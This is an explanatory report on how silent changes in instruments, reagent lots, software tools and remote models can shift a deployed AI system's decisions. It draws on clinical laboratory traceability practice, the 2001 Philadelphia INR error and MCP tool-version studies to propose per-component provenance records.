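# Silent changes in the instruments and tools that deployed AI depends on

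## How a model's behaviour can change when nobody has changed the model

In a retrospective test of an AI system for breast screening, the share of women the system would have recalled for further examination roughly tripled after the X-ray machines received new software, although nobody had changed the AI. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review that sets out the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. Other AI systems face the same hazard because they take their inputs from sensors, laboratory tests, databases and other companies' software, and a change in any of these can change the system's output.

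An upstream component is anything outside the model that supplies its inputs or carries out its requests. A change to an upstream component is silent if it raises no error and nobody announces it to those who depend on the component.

### The model is one link in a chain

A deployed system is a chain of steps that starts with a fact about the world, such as whether a woman has a tumour or how much sugar is in a patient's blood. An instrument turns that fact into a signal. Data processing turns the signal into the numbers or pixels that the model takes in, and may convert units, fill gaps or sharpen an image along the way. The model computes a score. A decision threshold, the value above which someone acts, turns the score into a yes or a no. A yes leads to an action, such as sending a letter that calls the woman back.

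Let *t* be the true state, *m* the instrument, *g* the processing, *f* the model and *c* the threshold. The system acts when *f*(*g*(*m*(*t*))) ≥ *c*. Freezing the model fixes only *f*, so a change in *m* or *g* can still alter the decision, just as a change in *f* would. Even an unchanged threshold can become wrong, because it was chosen for the scores that the old *m* and *g* produced.

Li and Plebani (2026) argue in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that what surrounds a trained model shapes a system's clinical behaviour at least as much as the model does. Their examples include preprocessing code, input feature definitions, data interfaces, thresholds, software dependencies and the runtime environment.

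An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, so the chain continues after the model. The agent sends a request to a tool, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools. The tool's result becomes the agent's next input, so the tool comes both before and after the model in the chain. The tool may even be another model, which a provider serves at an endpoint, a network address that other programs can call. The provider can replace that model without changing the address.

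A model mixes its input signals together, so a shift in the values of one input can alter the importance and use of all the rest. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, named this problem CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The same paper describes how even an improvement to an input can do harm. If a signal has long been slightly wrong, the model has probably adapted to the error, and its output suffers at once when somebody upstream quietly corrects the signal.

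### Loud and silent changes

Some upstream changes cause visible errors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an agent that manages code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When GitHub moves to a new version of its programming interface, the format of the responses changes, several fields disappear, and the agent's calls start to return errors, which someone can investigate. After a silent change, the call still succeeds and returns a value of the right type in the right place, but the value is wrong.

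*AgentCheck* (2026), which presents a workbench for testing agents, similarly divides the faults it injects into tools into two groups. The first consists of late responses, server errors, refusals of access, and renamed or removed fields. In the second, the tool returns no error code, but the data are out of date, contradict another tool's data, answer a different question or are empty. The groups can overlap, because whether a removed field causes a visible error depends on the receiving code. A strict program stops when the field is absent, while a lenient one writes a zero and continues.

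Agents, too, are more likely to miss a failure when the tool doesn't report an error. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated 91.3% of failures as problems when the tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. The agents also reported problems that did not exist, at a rate of 26.8%. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate for wrong values was about half the rate for error messages.

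A change that a model provider announces in its release notes can still go unnoticed at a hospital or bank where nobody reads them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release is not a change event inside the customer's institution. Traditional change control, an organisation's procedure for reviewing alterations to its own systems, would therefore not catch it.

Whether a change is silent has little to do with how fast it happens. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates "soft" failures, in which slow shifts in the data wear down performance, from "hard" ones, in which a single highly unusual input, such as an unreadable image, causes a sudden error. The mammography case fits neither description well, because the software changed abruptly but the problem affected the whole run of images rather than just one. Rotalinti and colleagues treat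 speed as a separate question, and suggest that gradual drift might take five to ten years and abrupt drift days or weeks.

### The forms a change can take

The table gives the main forms, each with one example. The light boxes, the diagnosis codes and the scanner come from Rotalinti and colleagues, and the network default comes from Kim and Kang's *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026). The other examples are invented.

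| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Offset or scale | The bulbs in a light box for eye tests dim with age, and measured visual acuity shifts. |
| Unit | A laboratory starts to report glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, and 90 becomes 5. |
| Default value | A tool for Microsoft's Azure cloud used to leave public network access on unless told otherwise; its next release leaves it off. |
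| Missing field | A hospital feed stops sending smoking status, and the processing code enters "non-smoker" for everyone. |
| Meaning of a field | A hospital moves from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, and the same diagnosis covers different patients. |
| Image processing | A software update alters the brightness of the pixels that a scanner produces. |
| Version of a remote model | A provider puts a new model behind an unchanged endpoint. |

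A crude change of unit is often easy to spot, since a glucose reading of 5 looks absurd beside one of 90. A changed default is harder to spot, because an identical request can have the opposite effect. Kim and Kang show this with two releases of GitHub's MCP server. Both accept a request to create a repository (a store for code) that gives only a name, but release 1.4 makes the repository private and release 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the description for 1.4 can correctly leave out the privacy field when it wants a private repository. If an update is half finished, or an operator has rolled it back, the request may reach a machine that runs 1.3, and the code becomes public.

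To test how easily this happens, Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the server behind a router that ignored the content of requests. They recorded the requests locally so that no real repositories were created. Every request that followed the new description but reached an old copy would have created a public repository. Explicitly specifying that the repository should be private prevented this.

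In other cases a tool's behaviour changes while its description stays the same. One release of DBHub, a tool that agents use to query databases, altered a database even though the user had set it to read-only. A later release, with the same relevant description, refused the same call in all five runs. The newer behaviour is plainly better, but anyone who compared only the descriptions would have missed the change.

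A tool's behaviour can change even when its version number stays the same. For *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent fixed test requests to 16 real MCP servers and repeated them later. They had to reinstall four of the servers in between, and three more tools then behaved differently, even though the researchers had reinstalled the recorded versions. This may be because a version number covers the package itself but not necessarily everything the package depends on.

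For remote models the evidence is harder to interpret. Guan and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 answered questions from a radiology training examination and, when asked again several months later, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that could be ordinary randomness, since language models often give different answers to the same question on the same day. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs with no injected fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks in that paper were longer and the models were different, but interpreting the 25.5% requires knowing how often the answers would have differed if the model had not changed.

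### A changed instrument or a changed population

Inputs can also change because the world has changed. When cancer screening resumed after the COVID-19 pandemic, clinics found more cancers, and more of them at an advanced stage, because people had missed appointments. An AI system that flagged more patients in those months may have been right to do so. Similarly, one tool in *ProbeID* returned different air-quality readings from one call to the next, which is correct behaviour for a weather service.

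Write *T* for the true quantity and *X* for the value that reaches the model. The distribution of recorded values is

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*X* | *T*) *P*(*T*),

where the sum runs over the possible true quantities. A change in the population alters *P*(*T*). A change in the instrument or the processing alters *P*(*X* | *T*), the way in which truth becomes data. Either can push the recorded values up by the same amount, and the recorded values alone cannot always reveal which of the two has moved. The right responses differ: correct the measurement if the instrument has moved, and leave the higher numbers alone if the patients really are sicker.

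Standard terms blur this distinction a little. Rotalinti and colleagues list population change and change of measurement method as two causes of "covariate drift", meaning any change in the distribution of the inputs. Guan and colleagues define the similar term "covariate shift" more narrowly, as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and outcome the same. A faulty instrument usually changes that relation. If it reads 2 units high, a patient with a recorded value of 48 now has the disease risk previously associated with a recorded 46. A correction method that assumes a stable relation would then be relying on a false assumption.

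### Words from measurement

In laboratory medicine, an assay is a procedure that measures the amount of a substance in a sample. Its results can be affected by both random scatter, where repeated measurements of one sample fall on either side of the true value, and bias, a systematic difference between measured and true values. Averaging repeated measurements reduces scatter but not bias.

Instrument calibration sets how an instrument converts its signal into a reported value. *Glossary* (Theodorsson, 2022) describes two steps. The laboratory first measures calibrators, which are materials of known value, to establish how the signal depends on the value. It then uses that relation to convert the signal from an unknown sample into a result. If the values assigned to the calibrators are wrong, the error carries over into every later result.

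A lot is one manufactured batch of reagent or calibrator. Manufacturers intend each lot to be uniform, but a new lot can differ slightly from the last and bias results even when the instrument, procedure and product name are the same. To catch this, laboratories repeatedly measure control samples, which have an expected result, to check that the system still behaves as before. For an AI system, the control sample could be a stored image or a fixed prompt.

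A result is traceable if someone can link it to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each with its uncertainty. A shop's scales are traceable if an inspector checked them with weights that a laboratory had compared with a national standard, and if each comparison is documented. The uncertainty grows at every step. *Terminology*, by Wielgosz and Maniguet, quotes the international definition with a caution that traceability guarantees neither that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose nor that nobody has made a mistake.

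A control or reference material is commutable if it responds to different measurement methods in the same way as real patient samples do. A control that isn't commutable can fail to show a shift in patients' results, or show one that hasn't happened.

The word "calibration" has a second meaning in statistics and machine learning, which causes a good deal of confusion when laboratories use AI. There it means the match between predicted probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a large group an 80% risk of having a disease, about 80% of them turn out to have it. A model can be badly calibrated even when its inputs come from a well-calibrated analyser, and it can be well calibrated despite a bad instrument if it has adapted to that instrument's errors. "Recalibration" is even more ambiguous, since it can mean correcting an instrument, an input value, a model's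 output or a decision threshold.

### A small bias at a cut-off

An invented example shows how much a small bias can affect results. Suppose a blood value follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6, and doctors treat anyone at or above 48 as positive. The cut-off is (48 − 40)/6 = 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so 9.1% of people count as positive.

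A new reagent lot now adds 2 to every result. The cut-off is then only (48 − 42)/6 = 1 standard deviation above the mean, and 15.9% of people test positive. The mean has risen by only 5%, from 40 to 42, but the number of positives has risen by about three quarters. In every thousand people, 68 more test positive, all of them with true values between 46 and 48. No single result looks odd, because the shift is only a third of the normal spread between people. This has happened in practice with biased NHS diabetes tests.

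The opposite shift is harder to notice. Suppose the doctors chose 48 while the analyser was reading 2 units too high, and the manufacturer then corrects the fault. Values fall by 2, and the share of positives drops from 9.1% to 4.8%. Nearly half of the people the cut-off used to catch now fall below it, and they have no reason to complain about a good result. This is a numerical example of the case in the 2015 Google paper, where an upstream improvement disrupts a decision rule that had been fitted to the error.

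When a model scores a measurement before the threshold is applied, a shift in the measurement also shifts the scores, though the model may amplify or dampen the change. Good results on past data don't rule this out. Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers then ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, they found a shift in the data that required them to recalibrate the threshold.

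The most popular accuracy measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), may not reveal such a shift, because it measures ranking. Across all possible pairs of one person with the disease and one without, the AUC is the share in which the person with the disease has the higher score. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If every score rises by 2, the order within each pair stays the same, and so does the AUC. *proxymate* (2026) gives the general proof. If *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the scores of a person with the disease and a person without it, then for any strictly increasing function *h*, *S*₁ > *S*₀ holds exactly when *h*(*S*₁) > *h*(*S*₀), so the probability that defines the AUC cannot change.

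*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, and the model's AUC in the paper's data is 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get a probability below 1%, so the 10% rule would advise against advanced surgery for everybody.

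In the simplest case, when all the readings shift together, the AUC does not reveal the change, but in other cases it may. If only some of a hospital's machines have changed, pairs of patients measured on different machines can swap order, and the AUC may fall. It may also move if the instrument has a maximum reading, because different high values then become ties, or if the model combines the shifted input with others in a complicated way. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that developers report a plot of predicted against observed risk and a measure of clinical usefulness alongside the AUC. Guan and colleagues describe models of acute kidney injury that ranked patients about equally well over nine years while their probabilities drifted away from the outcomes. Changes in patients and disease rates, rather than in instruments, caused that drift, but anyone who had followed only the ranking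 would have missed it.

### Why clinical laboratories are a useful comparison

A doctor who prescribes a drug based on a blood result does not see the analyser or know which lot of reagent it used. Users of an AI system are in much the same position with the sensors and tools that feed it. Li and Plebani write that a laboratory result depends on the method, unit, calibration system, reagent lot and instrument platform used to produce it. Two results with the same name and unit may therefore not be interchangeable, and a model trained on results from one platform may do worse on results from another.

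Laboratories also cannot stop their suppliers from changing things, since each lot of reagent runs out and the next has to replace it. Parts of the computer industry have instead kept their interfaces stable. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* notes that Intel's x86 instruction set has stayed backward compatible since 1978, and that a standard from 1988 still fixes how programs read and write files on many systems. The tools and remote models that agents use have nothing comparable so far. Their suppliers change them often and sometimes without warning, so users are closer to the laboratory's position than to that of a programmer with a stable processor.

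Li and Plebani note a limit to this comparison. A laboratory can often check a disputed result against a certified material with an independently established value. Much of what AI systems produce has no such reference. Even a good set of curated test cases does not pass an assigned value down a chain of calibrations.

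## Recording where each input comes from and what it is measured against

ISO 17511:2020, an international standard for diagnostic tests, sets out how manufacturers should link a patient's test result to a reference. A trusted method assigns a value to a material, that material calibrates the next method, and so on until the chain reaches the hospital's analyser.

### From the reference method to the patient

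Before any of this can start, somebody has to define the quantity. Rigo-Bonnin, Díaz-Troyano and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion for the description*, ask laboratories to name the fluid, the substance, the kind of quantity and the unit. "Glucose" would be too vague, whereas the concentration of glucose in serum, in millimoles per litre, would do. In a full chain, the value then passes down in five steps:

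1. A reference laboratory measures a material with the best available method. It issues a certificate with the material's value, the uncertainty of that value and a statement of traceability. According to *Cooperation in publicly funded reference material production*, this certificate is what separates a certified reference material from an ordinary one.
2. The manufacturer of the test calibrates its own in-house method with the certified material. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* adds that the material has to be commutable, since otherwise the value it hands down will not hold for patients' samples.
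3. With that method the manufacturer assigns a value to a "working calibrator", and *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability* describes how this in turn passes accuracy on to the calibrators that the manufacturer sells.
4. The hospital laboratory calibrates its analyser with the purchased calibrator.
5. The analyser measures the patient's sample.

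If the uncertainties that the steps contribute are independent, their squares add up:

*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …)

The hospital does not need to calculate the upper part of this sum, because the uncertainty that the manufacturer states for its calibrator should already include everything above it. Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues give glucose figures from their own hospital near Barcelona. At 3.42 millimoles per litre, the calibrator contributed an uncertainty of 0.045 and the long-term scatter of the analysers contributed 0.072, which combine to √(0.045² + 0.072²) = 0.085. Doubling this gives a range of 3.42 ± 0.17, which should cover the true value about 95% of the time. Averaging repeated measurements would not reduce the calibrator's 0.045.

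Some traceability chains end at a higher-level reference than others. In the same hospital, potassium results trace back to the International System of Units. Results for thyrotropin, a hormone that controls the thyroid, trace back only to a batch of World Health Organization (WHO) material whose content experts have fixed by agreement, in arbitrary units. For clozapine, a psychiatric drug, the chain ends at calibrators that the hospital weighed out itself. For several tests, the manufacturer had stated only the reference material or only the method, and Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues recorded the missing item as "not declared". They also remark that few clinical laboratories know the traceability of their results.

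### When no reference exists

Many substances have no reference method or certified material. Laboratories then fall back on harmonisation, which means making different methods agree with one another without knowing which is right. According to Li and Plebani, the usual means are agreed procedures, commutable materials that all the methods measure, and conversion formulas derived from data.

Suppose three methods read the same pooled serum as 8, 10 and 12. The manufacturers could agree to call it 10 and rescale their calibrators. A patient could then move between hospitals without a jump in results, and doctors could share a decision threshold. The true value might still be 11. If a better method later established this, all three methods would have to be rescaled together, and every threshold and model based on the old numbers would have to be updated.

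Sometimes only part of a result can be traced to a reference. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and laboratories report the share of fragments that carry a particular mutation. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* notes that many of these measurements lack a universally accepted reference method or material. It suggests digital PCR, which splits a sample into thousands of tiny portions and counts those containing the mutation, as a possible reference method for at least the number of molecules. The laboratory would record which parts of the result have such a reference and which do not.

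Li and Plebani advise anyone who builds a model on laboratory data to record the method, unit, calibration route, instrument and reagent alongside standardised results. Where results are only harmonised, they recommend recording how far the methods agree and testing the model on results from each method it will be used with.

### The INR, a formula with a parameter that depends on the reagent

The international normalised ratio (INR) is a measure of how slowly blood clots. Doctors use it to set the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents dangerous clots but causes bleeding if the dose is too high. The laboratory adds a reagent called thromboplastin to the patient's plasma and times the clot. Some thromboplastins slow down much more than others when the patient is on warfarin, so the raw seconds from two laboratories are not comparable. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in PT/INR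 harmonization across the total testing process*, give the formula that the WHO introduced in 1983 to deal with this:

INR = (patient's time / normal time)^ISI

The normal time is the average for healthy people. The exponent, the International Sensitivity Index (ISI), describes how the reagent compares with a reference thromboplastin. A less sensitive reagent produces a smaller ratio, so it needs a higher ISI to reach the same result.

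If a patient's plasma takes twice the normal time to clot, an ISI of 1.0 gives an INR of 2.0, and an ISI of 1.4 gives 2^1.4, or 2.64. If the reagent's ISI is 1.4 but the laboratory's computer uses 1.0, a patient whose correct INR is 3.0, the top of the usual target range of 2 to 3, gets a report of 2.2. A doctor who raises the dose until the report shows 2.5 will bring the patient's true INR to 2.5^1.4, or 3.6. The error doesn't show up in samples from healthy people, because their ratio is about 1, and 1 to any power is 1.

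The ISI depends on the instrument as well as the reagent. Some instruments detect a clot by a change in the light passing through the plasma and others by a change in the plasma's movement, so they stop timing at slightly different moments. Zou and colleagues therefore treat reagent and instrument as one measuring system, and a manufacturer's ISI holds only for the combinations on which the manufacturer validated it. To check or set the ISI locally, a laboratory has to test at least 20 normal samples and 60 from patients on stable treatment, which many laboratories don't do.

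The INR formula also assumes that a patient's clotting factors fall together, as they do under warfarin. In advanced liver disease they don't, and Zou and colleagues cite differences of 15–20% between reagents with ISIs of 0.9 and 1.7, even though both had equivalent calibration. A complete description of the INR as an input would therefore state which patients its calibration is valid for.

The ISI is also the largest source of uncertainty at the top of the INR's calibration chain. *Measurement uncertainty of ISO 17511:2020 compliant and globally standardized PT/INR test results* (van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues, 2026) examines a new reference system in which four laboratories use the same WHO thromboplastin and a manual timing method. The system's designers started from a target INR of 2.5 and a tolerable error of 0.5 either way, or 20%. They halved this to get a standard uncertainty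 of 10% for the patient's result, then allotted a third of that, 3.3%, to the calibration laboratories, leaving the other two thirds for manufacturers and hospitals.

The paper combines three sources of uncertainty, on a logarithmic scale:

*u*² = (ISI × *u*ₚ)²/*n* + (ISI × *u*ₙ)²/*m* + (ln *R* × *u*ᵢ)²

Here *R* is the ratio of the two times, and *u*ₚ, *u*ₙ and *u*ᵢ are the standard deviations of the log patient time, the log normal time and the ISI. The numbers of determinations of each time are *n* and *m*. For a plasma with a ratio of 2.60 and an INR of 2.81, the three terms are about 0.00003, 0.00015 and 0.00082. Their sum gives an uncertainty of 3.2%, just inside the allowance, and the ISI accounts for about four fifths of that sum.

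That estimate comes from only four laboratories and used freeze-dried plasmas that were not commutable, so it does not give the uncertainty in an ordinary hospital. The remaining budget may also be smaller than planned, because van der Helm and colleagues expect the calibration laboratories to need about half of the 10% once a second reference thromboplastin is added to the chain. Manufacturers and hospitals would then share the other half.

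### The Philadelphia error

Between 4 June and 25 July 2001, the laboratory of St. Agnes Medical Center in Philadelphia calculated INRs with the wrong ISI. According to CDC's *Adverse Events and Deaths Associated With Laboratory Errors at a Hospital* (2001), the laboratory reported 2,146 tests with correct clotting times but INRs that were too low. Nothing in the reports looked wrong, and some doctors responded to the low INRs by raising the dose of warfarin.

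Phillips, Fazlollah and Goldstein (2001) reported in *Hospital lab error re PT/INR a 'system failure' causing 5 deaths* that the hospital listed 932 patients with wrong results and at first feared that five had died because of them. The city's medical examiner eventually attributed three deaths to brain haemorrhages from excessive doses, according to the South Philly Review. In a statement summarised in *Lab error kills two patients*, the hospital credited discovery of the error to a patient who questioned his dose.

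The state's investigation, as Susan FitzGerald reported it in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that October, found that staff had entered the ISI for a new reagent they had ordered, but the delivery contained the same reagent as before, and they went on using it. People often retell this as a case in which the reagent changed and the ISI did not, and CDC's early account, which mentions a new reagent that the laboratory had failed to verify, can be read that way. The direction of the error supports the state's version. The laboratory was moving to a more sensitive test, and a more sensitive reagent has a lower ISI. Applying a lower ISI to the old reagent makes every raised INR too low.

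So the laboratory updated its formula for a reagent that was not in the machine. A record copied from the purchase order would have contained the same mistake. CDC advised laboratories to confirm the ISI for the lot and instrument in use, and to give doctors the clotting time along with the INR.

Ten years later, US laboratories had mostly learned the lesson. *INR practice gaps found in Q-Probes* (Lusky, 2011) describes a survey of 98 laboratories by the College of American Pathologists. The College's accreditation rules require laboratories to check the INR calculation after changing reagent lots or instruments. In 195 such checks, laboratories twice failed to confirm that the calculation used the right ISI, and five times had no document showing that the ISI suited the reagent and instrument. None of the checks turned up an actual error.

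Fewer laboratories had a procedure for rechecking the ISI after changes outside the required list. Only 39% had one for instrument repairs, and 62% for software or instrument upgrades. The surveyors had asked about repairs because they knew of a laboratory whose instrument had the correct ISI before the vendor's technician visited and a different one afterward. The staff noticed that the INRs were off and traced the cause. The equivalent for an AI system would be a supplier's engineer restoring a sensor's factory settings.

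### A calibration chain and an audit trail

Li and Plebani call the traceability that ISO 17511 demands "metrological" and describe a second kind, "algorithmic traceability". A model's output has algorithmic traceability if someone can reconstruct how the system produced it: where the data and labels came from, how the code transformed them, which version of the model ran, and what changed afterwards.

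A system can have either one without the other. A hospital might keep perfect logs of a model that runs on badly calibrated glucose results, or feed a model well-calibrated results without knowing which version of it produced last month's scores. Good inputs also do not make a model's output a measurement. Li and Plebani would assess a model that estimates a quantity directly, for instance by counting cells in an image, much like any other measuring procedure. A model that turns existing results into a risk score needs different evidence, such as tests on patients from other hospitals.

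They also line up the parts of the two systems in a table, which the following version shortens and rewords.

| In a laboratory | Nearest counterpart in an AI system | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Reference method | The definition of what the model should predict, and the rules for labelling it | Agreement among experts is not a reference method |
| Certified reference material | A curated dataset of documented origin | The dataset has no certified value to pass down |
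| Manufacturer's calibrators | Data preparation and training | A better fit does not calibrate the inputs |
| Chain of calibrations | Records of data, code, model versions and changes | The records show how an output arose, without tying it to a reference value |
| Uncertainty budget | Stated uncertainty of each prediction | The right method depends on the task |
| Comparison between laboratories | Tests at independent sites | Success at some sites does not guarantee it at others |

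The second row gives their main warning, that a curated dataset is not a certified reference material. This matters when a check fails. If an analyser reads a certified material 5% too high, by more than the uncertainties can explain, the laboratory has good reason to blame the analyser. If a model disagrees with 5% of the labels in a test set, either the model or the labels may be wrong, and the dataset has no certificate stating how large the label errors could be. The dataset can still show that the model's behaviour has changed since last month, a more modest use but often the one that matters here.

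In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls for a measurement science for AI, arguing that AI evaluation has little metrology and that its results mostly cannot be compared. He divides an AI system into layers. At the lowest layer, the chips, engineers can trace power and voltage to standard units. At the higher layer of behaviour, evaluators have to infer properties such as capability from test scores, as psychologists infer intelligence. A leaderboard shows that one model ranks above another but not by how much, so the difference between two ranks is not a quantity that can be traced or corrected.

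*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with several contributors from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, points to metrology for ways to combine random and systematic errors into one uncertainty. It also lists unstable handling of model versions among the reasons AI results are hard to reproduce. Neither paper gives hospitals a reference for checking a remote tool. For most such tools, the entry under "measured against" will at best be a set of the user's own test cases, and it may have to be left blank.

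### What to write down for each upstream component

Li and Plebani propose that every laboratory model should have a "digital traceability dossier" describing its purpose, data, versions and validation. For each laboratory input, the dossier would also record the substance, unit, measuring procedure, platform, calibration status and any known uncertainty. They have not tested whether such dossiers prevent harm, and the survey of INR checks suggests that even laboratories with a checklist leave some items incomplete. But a dossier takes little work, and without one nobody can tell which outputs a change has affected.

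Extending the idea from laboratory inputs to software tools and remote models gives the following procedure. The first job is to list the upstream components by following one real case through the system, from the instrument to the action. An architecture diagram is a poor substitute, because it shows what the designers intended to connect. For each component the record then needs these entries:

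- **Owner.** This means the supplier, and also a named person on the user's side who receives the supplier's notices and reads them. If technicians or administrators can alter the component, they belong here as well.
- **Version.** Take it from the component itself, such as the label on the reagent in the machine or the version in a tool's response.
- **Unit and meaning.** A field called "glucose" needs its unit and fluid. A field called "risk" needs a definition and a time span.
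- **Settings.** List the values that apply when a request leaves something out, and send the important ones explicitly. The user then no longer depends on the supplier's defaults, as with the GitHub request that named the repository private.
- **Reference and uncertainty.** If the supplier does not declare them, write "not declared".
- **Notice terms.** State which changes the supplier has promised to announce, how far ahead and by what route.
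- **Pinning.** To pin a component is to fix it to one version. The record should state what the user can pin, and until when.

Li and Plebani suggest using simulation to trace measurement error through a complicated model. For example, if a model receives an INR of 2.6 with a standard uncertainty of 10%, an analyst can draw a thousand values around 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.26, run the model on each, and count how often the recommendation changes. If it changes in 300 of the runs, the recommendation depends heavily on measurement error, and a small bias from the next reagent lot could change it for many similar patients.

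Pinning is easiest for software that users run on their own machines, though they also have to pin the packages it loads. A laboratory can buy a large supply of one reagent lot, but the lot will expire. Some providers of remote models offer dated versions as well as a general name that always points to the newest one. A customer who calls a dated version knows which model it is getting until the provider retires that version. With many remote tools, the customer can pin the format of requests and responses but not the database or model behind the tool. A fingerprint of the tool's description is also worth storing, although the tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

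The entry on notice terms should also show whether the supplier officially supports the feature. For years, anyone could add "num=100" to the address of a Google search to get 100 results on a page. Companies that track website rankings used this in programs that read the results automatically. In September 2025 Google disabled the parameter, and later confirmed that it was not officially supported. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025) describes the problems this caused for the tracking tools.

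The removal also seems to have lowered Google's count of "impressions", the number of times a site's pages appeared in search results, which few people would have connected with it. Tyler Gargula, an analyst, looked at about 320 sites and found that impressions had fallen for 87.7% of them. Another analyst, Serge Bezborodov, saw a drop of about 25% within a week across 1,000 sites. Google had probably been counting the automated programs as viewers, in which case the lower figures were more accurate. Both analyses are social media posts that compare figures from before and after the removal, and they concern search statistics, not AI products. A site owner who relied on the count would have seen a loss of audience that may not have been real, and no notice terms covered the change.

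### A filled-in record

In this example, a hospital system suggests warfarin doses. It takes the INR from the hospital's laboratory and uses a remote tool to check whether the patient's other drugs interact with warfarin. All details of the example are invented.

| Entry | Laboratory input | Remote tool |
|---|---|---|
| Component | INR from the coagulation laboratory | Drug-interaction lookup, called through MCP |
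| Owner | Laboratory manager; analyser and reagent from company A, whose technicians can reset the analyser | Company B; the hospital's pharmacy systems lead reads its notices |
| Version | Reagent lot 4471, scanned from the vial; analyser software 6.2 | Interface 2.3; database version not disclosed |
| Unit and meaning | Ratio without a unit; valid for patients on warfarin, unreliable in liver disease | Severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (never combine) |
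| Settings | ISI 1.08 and normal time 11.9 seconds, both for this lot on this analyser | Tool returns only levels 3 and 4 unless told otherwise; the hospital always requests all levels |
| Measured against | WHO reference thromboplastin, through company A's calibration | No external reference; 40 test queries with answers that two pharmacists agreed |
| Uncertainty | Not declared for the ISI | Not declared |
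| Notice terms | Laboratory gives two weeks' notice of a new lot | 30 days for a change of format; none for database updates |
| Pinning | Lot reserved until it expires on 30 November | Interface yes, database no |

The empty and awkward cells are the useful ones. Where a cell reads "Not declared", the laboratory manager can ask company A for the missing information. Because there is no notice for database updates, the hospital has to look for such changes itself. The 40 test queries are control samples and should not be treated as a reference. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability* likewise explains that laboratory controls sit at the bottom of the chain, level with the patient's sample, so they can show whether a system is steady but not whether it is accurate.

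The hospital should keep and number every version of this record, because a description of only the present state is of little help once something has changed. With each dose suggestion, it should store the number of the version in force and the details specific to that case. Li and Plebani call the fixed description of a variable "metadata" and the circumstances of a single observation "peridata", such as the time of sampling or damage to the blood cells in the tube. For the remote tool, the peridata would be the exact request, the full response and the time of the call.

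For the INR, the hospital should store the clotting time as well as the ratio. Suppose a patient's plasma took 28.9 seconds. With the settings in the table, the INR is (28.9/11.9)^1.08 = 2.6. If the laboratory finds in May that the ISI for lot 4471 should have been 1.20, it can recalculate the result as 2.9 without a new blood sample. Even if only the old INR survives, the formula

correct INR = (reported INR)^(correct ISI / ISI used)

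recovers the right value, as long as the normal time was correct and the record shows which ISI the laboratory used. No such formula exists for the drug-interaction tool. If company B replaces its database and keeps no copy of the old one, the stored responses are the only evidence of what the tool used to return.

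## Choosing test samples that react to a change as real cases do

The 40 test queries in the warfarin example can reveal a change in the drug-interaction tool only if their answers change when the answers for real patients do. Laboratories have the same problem with control samples, because a control is rarely plain blood from one patient.

### Why processed serum can behave differently from fresh serum

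A control must come in many identical portions that keep well, and some portions need the extreme concentrations that occur in disease. A sick patient cannot give that much blood, so producers pool donations, add more of the substance being measured ("spiking") and preserve the mixture with additives or by freeze-drying, as Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues explain in *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* (2024).

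This processing alters the matrix, which is everything in the sample except the substance of interest. A reference method should give the right value whatever the matrix, but a routine method may not. Vierbaum and colleagues expect more trouble with proteins, which have a complicated folded structure, than with small molecules such as urea. Routine tests for proteins often use antibodies that attach to one part of the protein. If freeze-drying bends that part out of shape, the antibody attaches less well and the reading falls, even though the amount of protein hasn't changed.

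This can cause a false alarm. Suppose a new reagent lot contains a slightly different antibody, which gives the same results on fresh serum as the old one but attaches poorly to the bent protein in the control. The control result drops and the laboratory suspects a fault, although patients' results are still correct.

The opposite error occurs when the new lot reacts to something that is in patients' blood but not in the control. For example, the reagent in the Jaffe method for measuring creatinine, a marker of kidney function, also reacts with glucose, haemoglobin and bilirubin, the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice. If a new lot reacted more strongly with bilirubin, jaundiced patients would get higher creatinine results, but a control with little bilirubin would read the same as before.

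### The test for commutability

A commutable control avoids both errors. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that commutability always concerns a pair of methods. A material can be commutable for methods A and B but not for A and C. For a laboratory worried about silent changes, the pair can be the same test with its old reagent and with a new one.

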